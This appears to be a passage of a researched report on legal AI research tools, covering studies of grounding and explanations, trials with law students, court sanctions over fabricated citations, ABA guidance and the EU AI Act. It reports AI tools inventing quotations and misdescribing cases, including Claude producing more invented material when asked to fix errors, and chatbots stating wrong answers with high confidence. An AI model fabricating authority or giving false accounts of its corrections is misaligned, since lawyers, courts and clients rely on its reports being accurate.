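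DeepSeek improved much less, so a vendor can't assume that every model will base its answer on the law it is given. The reason is unclear from this test, because each model also had to identify the relevant statute for the search, and DeepSeek may have chosen the wrong one. The scores without sources may also be a little low, because the models were instructed to refuse if they lacked information, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times.

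In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues revised statutes in 31 ways, such as adding a condition or changing the length of a prison sentence, and checked whether systems that predict court judgments changed their predictions correctly. The systems were reliable when the outcome should have stayed the same but did poorly when it should have changed. A system that ignored every revision would also look reliable in the first case.

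Changing only a case's name is a weaker test than changing the rule itself, because researchers can interpret the results in opposite ways. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) reports that 88% of the model's answers stayed the same when invented citations replaced the real ones in legal texts. The researchers found this reassuring because it suggested that the model was reading the text, not recalling famous cases. Sadhu and colleagues interpreted a similar result from their "Doe v. Roe" test as a sign that the model hadn't relied on the authority it named.

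Outside these tests, the evidence on how models handle conflicts is mixed. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports that models turning data into text scored only 0.05 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the data was false. With a different LLM judge, the measured drop was three to four times larger. In Vals AI's *CaseLaw*, a retired test on Canadian court decisions, models often relied on general knowledge despite instructions to use the documents.

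A model can also be wrong to follow a passage. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that GPT-4o and other models sometimes ignored a premise that contradicted their memory and sometimes followed it blindly. If a typing error in a database turned "60 days" into "6 days", the best answer would point out the conflict. A fair test should therefore make the altered rule look like a real amendment, with a date and a plausible number.

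None of these studies tested Westlaw's or Lexis's research tools. A law firm could run a rough version of their tests itself by asking about rules that changed in the past few months. If a tool consistently gives the new rule, and the rule changed after the model's training ended, the tool must be getting it from retrieved text. The firm would need to know when the training ended and repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

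## Do explanations help lawyers catch errors?

A law firm that has tested a tool on recent amendments knows roughly how far to trust it, but its lawyers still have to find the mistakes in each answer they use. It isn't obvious that explanations help them do this, and skeptics can make a good case that they don't.

### The skeptics' case

Each part of an explanation could itself be wrong. The veteran's lawyer could read a reasoning trace, a list of searches and a verdict on every proposition, but she would still have to read Rule 4, because none of those is law. Reading the rule first would give her the answer in a minute and make the rest unnecessary. A tidy explanation may lead her not to open the rule at all.

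One view is that a firm should ask how often a tool is right and rely on lawyers' own reading, not the tool's explanations, to catch errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested commercial tools on a survey of state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's AI tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. A lawyer who knows those figures will read the statutes herself for that kind of question, whatever explanation the tool gives.

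Checking AI output also costs money, and a study quoted in a commentary reposted on Xira argues that the time AI saves in legal practice counts only after subtracting that cost. The cost of errors that checking misses should be subtracted too. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because skipping the check has become more expensive than doing it. If so, lawyers will check anyway, and an explanation is useful only if it makes the check faster or better.

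The weak point in the skeptics' case is that an accuracy rate describes a large set of answers as a whole, so a lawyer can use it to decide how much to check but not where to look for errors.

### What a spot check is worth

Here are some invented figures. An answer has 12 citations, and each has an independent 5% chance of being misgrounded. The chance that at least one is bad is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

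A busy lawyer might check three of them at random. If exactly one of the 12 is bad, she has a 3/12 = 25% chance of finding it. If all three are fine, there is a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one of the other nine is bad. So about 15 minutes of reading has lowered the risk only from 46% to 37%. To be 90% sure of the whole answer, she would have to read ten of the 12.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model this problem for AI-written texts in general. They find that, for a fixed amount of checking, a passed check proves less as the text gets longer, and that it is especially weak evidence when errors are sparse. The same happens with the invented figures, where the chance that the whole answer is sound after three clean checks falls from 63% with 12 citations to 34% with 24.

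Errors probably cluster, because a model that misreads a rule early may attach several citations to the misreading. Clustering would make spot checks somewhat more useful.

### What a flag would save, and what it could miss

A tool that flags weak citations could tell the lawyer which ones to read. Suppose each takes five minutes, she always recognizes a bad citation when she reads it, and the tool wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. These figures are invented too:

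| What she reads | Citations per answer | Minutes | Answers with a bad citation left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every citation | 12 | 60 | 0% |
| Three at random | 3 | 15 | 37% |
| Flagged ones, if the tool catches 90% of bad citations | 1.7 | 8 | 6% |
| Flagged ones, if the tool catches 40% | 1.4 | 7 | 31% |

With the better flag, she saves about 52 minutes per answer and misses one bad citation in about every 17 answers, which is about 14 hours saved for each one missed. With the weaker flag, she saves only about two and a half hours for each one missed. Neither flag saves enough time to justify missing a bad citation for the veteran's deadline, but both might be fine for background reading.

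The two flags would also look the same and take about the same time to use. A lawyer can't tell which kind she has unless somebody measures how many bad citations the tool leaves unflagged, and the evidence on GANDR's flags suggests that this number could be high. It is probably sensible to read the flagged citations and any others that the case depends on.

### A trial with court files

The best evidence on legal readers concerns the checking of court papers rather than legal research. If someone sued over a debt never responds, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but it is supposed to confirm first that the papers meet certain requirements. Attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend about four minutes per case on this check.

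Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for the job. It works like this:

1. A search retrieves pages from the case file.
2. A language model copies out the quotations and tables that bear on a requirement.
3. Software looks for each one in the original file and discards any that it can't find.
4. The model marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation that cites the remaining quotations. The reader can open each one on its original page, usually highlighted.

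The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Students had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The analysis covers 408 reviews, 204 from each group, which is about half of the 792 that 66 students with 12 cases each would produce. The researchers compared the students' decisions with the majority labels of three research assistants.

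The three effects were quite different:

- **Accuracy** rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%.
- **Time** on each requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%.
- **Confidence** rose by 2.2 points out of 100, which could be chance.

The assistant made students faster and more accurate but not much more confident, which is close to what an explanation should do. It helped most when students had to find a fact in files that averaged 55 pages. For example, they made 62% fewer mistakes about whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt.

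The gain in accuracy doesn't show how many more errors students caught, though, because much of it came from fewer false alarms about papers that were in order. Students caught a defect that should have ended the case in nine of eleven reviews with the assistant and eight of eleven without it. On a different requirement, that the creditor not ask for more than its original complaint did, accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%, but students caught 17 of 18 defects with the assistant and 11 of 18 without it. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

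The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some of its wrong verdicts on points that students without the assistant had got right. The correct verdicts still helped more often than the wrong ones hurt.

The trial can't show how much of this was due to the quotations, because no group saw the verdicts without them. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time and students using it about 94%, so the students may have done well mainly by agreeing with the assistant.

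### Explanations and over-reliance

Worledge and colleagues chose quotations because of research outside law. They cite studies by Bansal and colleagues (2021), Jacobs and colleagues (2021) and Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Those explanations were free-form text or showed which parts of the input had influenced the model. They also cite Fok and Weld (2024) and the same Kim study for evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when an explanation lets them check the answer against evidence.

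This fits the Los Angeles results, where the help was greatest on tasks that take longer to do than to check. Finding the veteran's deadline is one such task, since locating Rule 4(a)(1)(B) may take a while but reading it takes seconds. Checking that no other rule shortens the deadline, however, means doing the search again.

### Trials on research and writing

Experiments on ordinary legal work have mostly measured speed and quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) compared two AI tools available in 2024, vLex's retrieval-based legal research product Vincent AI and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. They gave 127 law students six assignments, including writing a persuasive letter and analyzing a complaint. Each student did two with each tool and two without AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

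LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) describes an early version of the study. In that version, Vincent AI cut the time on five of the six assignments by 14% to 37% and raised quality on four by 8% to 15%. The quality improvements were mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The published version reports statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130%.

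In a trial of AI tools for legal work, graders found three hallucinations in the work students did with Vincent AI and 11 in the work they did with o1-preview. The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports about as many hallucinations without any AI as with Vincent AI. The graders counted only errors in the finished work, so the students may have used the sources Vincent AI provides to catch more of its errors, or Vincent AI may have made fewer to begin with. The tools also differed in their models and prompts, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the citations.

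*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. TaxProf Blog describes a 2026 study of Minnesota law students in which using AI early tended to improve weak first drafts and make the best ones worse. The gains in speed seem reliable, but none of these trials counted how many of the AI's errors the students noticed.

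There is less evidence from practicing lawyers. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's retrieval-based tool, which worked from a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including a failure to handle nuanced legal contexts. Experts can therefore spot many errors when they set out to evaluate a tool, but the study doesn't show how many they would spot on a deadline or whether the tool's citations helped.

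### Citations can raise trust on their own

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* includes a 2026 survey of 380 law students in India. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Bad experiences may make people more careful, but careful people also find more invented citations, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. About 71% of the students had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

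Showing students how retrieval works might have a similar effect without the bad experience. Koghee (2026) tried this with ten Dutch law students in *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. The students searched a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights and tried to get the right passage to the top of the results by changing two settings: the balance between matching words and matching meaning, and the minimum score a passage needed. Koghee also showed them a question for which no setting worked.

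She interviewed them before and after, and had them rate several statements from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How well they understood the system | 2.47 | 3.50 |
| How accurate they thought it was | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| Overall trust | 2.20 | 2.37 |

Only the change in understanding was statistically significant. But nine of the ten participants said the exercise had made them more cautious, and all ten said they wouldn't use the results without verifying them. One found the settings confusing and said their low trust "only got worse".

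Koghee concludes that this kind of insight produces better-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. The interviews make this plausible, but the thesis doesn't test it, because that would require comparing how much the students trusted the results with how often the results were right. The students were also wary from the start, and there was no comparison group.

Citations can make errors harder to catch. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people from the general public ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each short answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, which were relevant web pages for some participants and random pages from other participants' questions for the rest.

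People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and checking meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation.

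This experiment is the skeptics' best evidence because it shows that a worthless citation can raise trust if nobody looks at it. Lawyers have more reason to look than people paid two dollars to ask casual questions, so the 9.8% figure probably doesn't apply to them. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone caught a wrong answer.

Even the relevant citations were post-rationalized, because they came from a web search that the researchers ran after the chatbot had written its answer.

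### Links, quotations, verdicts and lists of searches

These ways of showing an explanation demand different work from the lawyer:

| Display | How it helps with the veteran's deadline | How it can fail | Tests on legal readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | It opens Rule 4. | She may not click, or may not find the right paragraph. | Only as part of a whole research tool |
| Highlighted quotation | It shows her the sentence with the deadline. | The highlight may leave out the words "except as provided in". | Tested on law students |
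| Verdict on each proposition | It shows her where to look first. | A missed error looks the same as a sound citation. | Tested for requirements in court files, but not for citation support |
| List of what the system searched and didn't find | It shows that the system never looked for exceptions. | The list may be long, and she has to know what is missing. | Apparently none |

The evidence is strongest for quotations. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that the skeptics are right to doubt extra text, but that AI can still help by highlighting the original, which gives the reader nothing new to verify.

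Highlights can also lead people to skip the surrounding text. If a tool highlighted only "within 30 days" in Rule 4(a)(1)(A), a hurried lawyer might miss the exceptions earlier in the same sentence. Vendors could reduce this risk by highlighting whole sentences and showing the neighboring paragraphs.

The list of searches is the only display in the table meant to help readers find what an answer leaves out. The Los Angeles assistant did this in a limited way by marking a requirement "Not Satisfied" when it couldn't find enough evidence in the file. But a reader can confirm that something is missing from a 55-page file by reading all of it, and nobody can read an entire legal database. A useful list would have to be short and specific, such as "Searched the federal appellate rules for exceptions to the 30-day deadline; did not search statutes."

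A confidence score is quicker to read than any of these, but chatbots' ratings of their own confidence are a poor guide to accuracy. In the same Indian study, three chatbots rated their confidence in each of 60 contract law answers from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 9 or 10 on 31.7% of the questions, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The prompt told them to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have made them sound more confident than usual.

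### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies shows practicing lawyers the same wrong answers with different explanations and counts how many errors they catch. An experiment could do that as follows:

1. Researchers collect answers to real research questions and have experts confirm that they are right.
2. They put one known error into a fifth of the answers. Some errors would be real cases that don't support the sentence, some would be overruled cases, and some would be missing exceptions.
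3. They assign practicing lawyers at random to five groups. One group gets the plain answer and ordinary access to a legal database. The others get the same plus links, highlighted quotations, verdicts or a list of searches.
4. The lawyers decide whether they would rely on each answer, mark anything wrong and rate their confidence. They don't know how many errors there are.

The main result would be

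errors caught per hour = seeded errors that the lawyers correctly identify / hours they spend

Researchers should report the share of errors missed alongside the number caught per hour, because lawyers can raise their hourly rate by skimming. A lawyer who catches six of ten errors in one hour scores 6.0, while one who catches nine in two hours scores 4.5, although most clients would prefer the second lawyer. Researchers should also count false alarms, since each one leads someone to try to fix a correct answer.

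The verdicts in the experiment should be wrong about as often as real ones are, and some of the seeded errors should go unflagged. Otherwise, the experiment would measure how well lawyers follow perfect flags, which no vendor can offer.

Such a study would be expensive but feasible. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of errors caught takes about 150 seeded errors per group, by a standard calculation that treats each error as independent. If one answer in five contains an error, each group would have to review 750 answers. At ten minutes per answer, the five groups would need about 625 hours of lawyers' time in total, and somewhat more in practice because results from the same lawyer tend to be similar.

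If the lawyers who saw only the plain answer caught as many errors per hour as everyone else and missed no more, the skeptics would be right, and vendors could stop adding panels to the screen. More likely, different displays would help lawyers catch different errors, with quotations exposing misread cases and lists of searches exposing missing exceptions. Vendors would then know which display to show for a question like the veteran's.

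## What courts, professional rules and the EU AI Act require to be shown

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for every authority in it, whatever tool found it. In American courts, the concern is whether each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for. Under professional rules, lawyers are also expected to understand the limits of their tools. The relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to tools for judges, which must keep logs and produce output that a judge can interpret.

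### Courts expect lawyers to read what they cite

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing it. This standard is close to the view that an explanation is a legal justification. To meet it in practice, she has to open and read each source, as the source-support view recommends.

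The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit took the same approach to appeals in March 2026. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the briefs. Quoting a California decision, he wrote that no court paper should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", whether it came from generative AI or any other source.

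Some of the cited cases did not exist, and others were real but irrelevant. The lawyers cited the Supreme Court's *Espinosa* decision to argue that the trial court had given their client too little time and no access to electronic filing. *Espinosa* is about a bankrupt debtor who never served a summons on a creditor.

The court also refused to excuse fake citations just because real authority supports the same point. So the veteran's lawyer could face a sanction for citing an invented case even if she is right about the 60 days.

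The two lawyers had to pay $15,000 each, all of the other side's reasonable attorneys' fees on appeal, and double costs. The sanctions were this high partly because the lawyers refused to answer the court's questions and accused it of harassment. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the false citations, a finding it did not need in order to sanction them.

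Other courts have treated the origin of an error as secondary. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court reprimanded a former federal prosecutor for fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois court imposed $60,000 in sanctions on a law firm and one of its lawyers. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, the court said it was concerned with the false authority and the lawyers' later misrepresentations, not the misuse of AI.

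A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows why the lawyer has to check the final version. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer had written the brief with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reprints at length, describes what happened next:

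1. A human law clerk reviewed the draft and found invented quotations.
2. The lawyer pointed out the errors to Claude and trusted it to correct them.
3. Claude invented more material.
4. The lawyer filed the second version without reviewing it.

The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The clerk's check had worked, but the lawyer did not file the draft it covered. A message from Claude that the quotations were now correct would not have helped him either, because Rule 11 required him to read the authorities himself.

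### What a court asks after finding a false citation

Before it imposed sanctions in *Whiting*, the court ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. Its questions show quite precisely what evidence judges want:

| Demand | What the answer could show | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| A Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every cited authority | Whether each source exists | A source for each proposition |
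| Highlighting on any material quoted from the cases | Whether the source contains those words | A source for each proposition |
| The names of the people who wrote the briefs, including any ghostwriter | Who was responsible | A record of the work |
| Whether they used generative AI | Where the errors may have come from | A record of the work |
| How they checked the citations | Whether anyone read the sources | A record of the work |

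The last three demands call for something like an audit trail of the lawyers' work, not the software's. A vendor's log could show that the tool retrieved Rule 4(a)(1)(B), and perhaps that somebody opened it, but not that the veteran's lawyer read the rule and compared it with her brief. She would need her own record of the check, such as a list of citations with the name of the person who read each one.

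The lawyers in *Whiting* claimed that privilege protected them from answering questions about whether and how they had checked the citations. The court disagreed because answering did not require them to disclose legal advice or drafts. Law firms should therefore expect to have to describe how they check citations if one turns out to be false.

Answering a court's questions honestly can reduce the penalty for misusing AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had not verified AI-written content and was not forthcoming when the court asked about it. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court as saying it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more open.

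Vaquill also quotes *Lnu v. Blanche*, a June 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and "disclose its source". Of all these orders, this one comes closest to requiring lawyers to explain where a false statement came from. But a lawyer can presumably comply by saying that she used a particular AI tool and failed to check its output, without explaining why the model wrote the statement.

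### What the record shows about specialist tools

The clearest case about a specialist tool is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). The judges became suspicious of a brief whose file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw. The brief cited real authorities but attributed to them three quotations that the judges couldn't find anywhere.

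The brief also misdescribed two real cases. The client was challenging an increase in his sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. The brief claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It also presented *Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he was a supervisor.

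The lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours. He conceded that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to verify them properly. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities did not absolve him, and warned that the risks remain even when a trusted legal technology company provides the tool.

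This is good evidence that a brief drafted with a specialist tool can contain misgrounded citations, but the opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel retrieved *Washington* and described it wrongly, or described it without having the text. An engineer would need the retrieved passages and the prompt to find out, but the court could decide Howe's responsibility without them.

*Lacey v. State Farm* is weaker evidence about specialist tools because the order mentions only "various AI tools". In that order, a special master (someone a judge appoints to handle part of a case) at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) found that about nine of the 27 citations in a ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the authorities did not exist.

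According to the ABA Journal, the lawyer who prepared the research named CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini in his declaration. The special master never matched the errors to tools, so it is unclear whether the invented cases came from a legal product or from Gemini, which is a general chatbot.

The special master traced how the errors passed between people. One lawyer sent an AI-generated outline to colleagues at another firm without saying where it came from, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. The original brief persuaded or at least intrigued the special master until he looked up the cases. When he asked about two citations he couldn't find, the lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen errors left in it. He struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

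The lawyer in *Fletcher* also named legal products, Casetext and vLex, among her sources. Vaquill reports that the court did not determine which source produced the errors.

### The database of false citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-generated errors in court papers. It held about 1,600 cases in June 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

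Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total therefore isn't a count of sanctions, and it excludes false citations that nobody noticed.

News reports often say that most of these errors come from general chatbots. This is true only of the entries that name a tool. Vaquill downloaded the database in October 2026 and looked at the 587 American entries that involved a lawyer:

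| Tool recorded | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" or "Unidentified" | 466 |
| A named tool | 117 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | About 57 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot, Gemini or Perplexity | 14 mentions in total |
| A product sold to lawyers | Roughly 30 to 40 |

The last four rows break down the 117 named entries, some of which name more than one tool. General chatbots are clearly the most often named, but the tool responsible is unknown for about four fifths of the lawyers' entries. The figures can't show whether specialist tools are safer, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each kind of tool.

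Checking that a cited case exists would miss many AI errors in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. About 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresentations of real cases and 20% false quotations.

The number of new cases may have started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very high. His explanation is plausible, but the latest figures could rise as people report older decisions to him. Courts may also be slower to notice a misread case than an invented one, so a fall in recorded cases wouldn't prove that misgrounding has become less common.

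### What professional rules ask lawyers to understand

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which states adapt into their own binding rules. Under it, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and can't do, though they don't have to be technical experts. They must also verify the tool's output to an appropriate degree.

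Vaquill quotes a passage in which the appropriate amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". This sounds more lenient than *Whiting*, which requires a lawyer to read every citation. The two are consistent if the flexibility applies mainly to work that isn't submitted to a court. For example, a lawyer might check only part of a list of background articles but still has to read every authority in a brief.

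A reasonable understanding of a research tool probably includes the main ways it fails, such as overlooking exceptions and citing sources that do not support its claims, but not how it calculates the similarity between two passages.

George Cardona, chief trial counsel for the State Bar of California, said in Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* that lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of how the technology works, what its limits are and what its terms allow it to do with client data. He also said that they must independently verify the output, "including analysis and citations".

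In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit cited the ABA opinion when it rejected Howe's excuse that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. It also faulted him for leaving the supervision of AI-generated work to staff. The court cited the Stanford audit as evidence that specialist tools make mistakes. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) sensibly cautions that the audit tested older products, but the audit still supports a general duty to check.

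Some newer rules focus on the filing itself. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Read narrowly, "accurately cited" might mean only that the name, volume and page are right. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Standing Order on AI* (2026), in a version labeled as a first draft, is harder to read that narrowly because it relies on Rule 11 and on the Fifth Circuit's statement that lawyers must ensure that both the authority and the legal propositions are "trustworthy".

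### Which legal research tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that can put a system in this class. Point 8 includes systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to particular facts. It also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

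Point 8 doesn't cover a lawyer's ordinary research for a client, because she is not a judicial authority and doesn't act for one. This is true even though a judge may later read the result. Point 8 may apply if she sits as an arbitrator and uses the same tool to help decide the dispute.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines mainly by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor that sells similar software to law firms and courts could have high-risk duties only for the courts' version. A court that adapted a tool sold to law firms to help decide cases might take on the provider's duties itself under Article 25.

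Some tools for courts also fall outside the high-risk class. The Act's introductory text excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments. Article 6(3) exempts certain systems that pose no significant risk, including some that only perform a preparatory task. A vendor might argue with some force that a simple search engine for statutes is preparatory. The argument seems weak for a tool used to determine for a judge which deadline applies, since point 8 expressly covers both research and applying law to facts.

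Articles 12 to 14 were due to apply to Annex III systems on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027.

### What the Act asks tools for judges to show

Four articles bear most directly on explanation:

| Article | Requirement | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events, so that people can trace its operation and identify risks. | A record of retrieval and generation |
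| 13 | Its operation is transparent enough for the court to interpret the output and use it appropriately. | Depends on what the court needs in order to interpret it |
| 14 | The people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. | A source for each proposition |
| 86 | Someone whom a decision harms can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. | A legal justification, plus a record of how the court used the system |

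Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging but doesn't specify what a legal research system must log. Its detailed minimum list applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. A legal vendor could record the time of each question and little else, then claim to comply. A court could reasonably disagree, because the article is meant to make tracing possible and nobody could use such a log to tell a failed search from a misread passage.

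Other articles require providers and deployers (here, the courts) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That may be too short for a legal dispute, because the record of the research could be gone if someone challenges a ruling a year later.

**Article 13** requires instructions that include the system's accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so it is hard to argue that every system must be able to explain each answer.

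Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. The article doesn't prescribe a particular display. For a tool that researches deadlines, a link to the full rule would probably serve this purpose better than a confident summary, because the judge could read one paragraph and disagree with the tool.

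**Article 86** gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (most parts of the annex are covered), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

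### Whether any of these rules requires a faithful explanation

Suppose a judge's research tool gives the right deadline and cites the right rule, but the citation is post-rationalized. An American lawyer could use the same answer in a brief without breaking Rule 11 if she had read the cited rule and confirmed that it applied. Under Opinion 512, she would at most be expected to know that a citation may not show where the model's answer came from.

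The best argument that the AI Act requires more rests on Articles 13 and 14. A judge who thinks the cited rule led the model to its answer has misinterpreted the output, and might trust the tool too much after the rule is next amended. But a vendor could correct that mistake by telling judges that its citations show what supports the answer, not why the model gave it. Neither article clearly requires the vendor to measure which passages influenced the answer.

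Article 86 comes closer, because an explanation of the system's role should at least be true. A court might explain that the judge used the tool to find rules on deadlines, read three of them and relied on one. This explanation describes how the judge used the tool, so the court can know it without looking inside the model.

The case is harder when a judge copies the tool's conclusion without reading the rule. A legal justification written afterwards could be sound and still misrepresent how the court reached its decision. Article 86 would then seem to require the court to admit that it had adopted the tool's answer. It is less clear whether the court would also have to find out why the model gave that answer, which most courts could not do.
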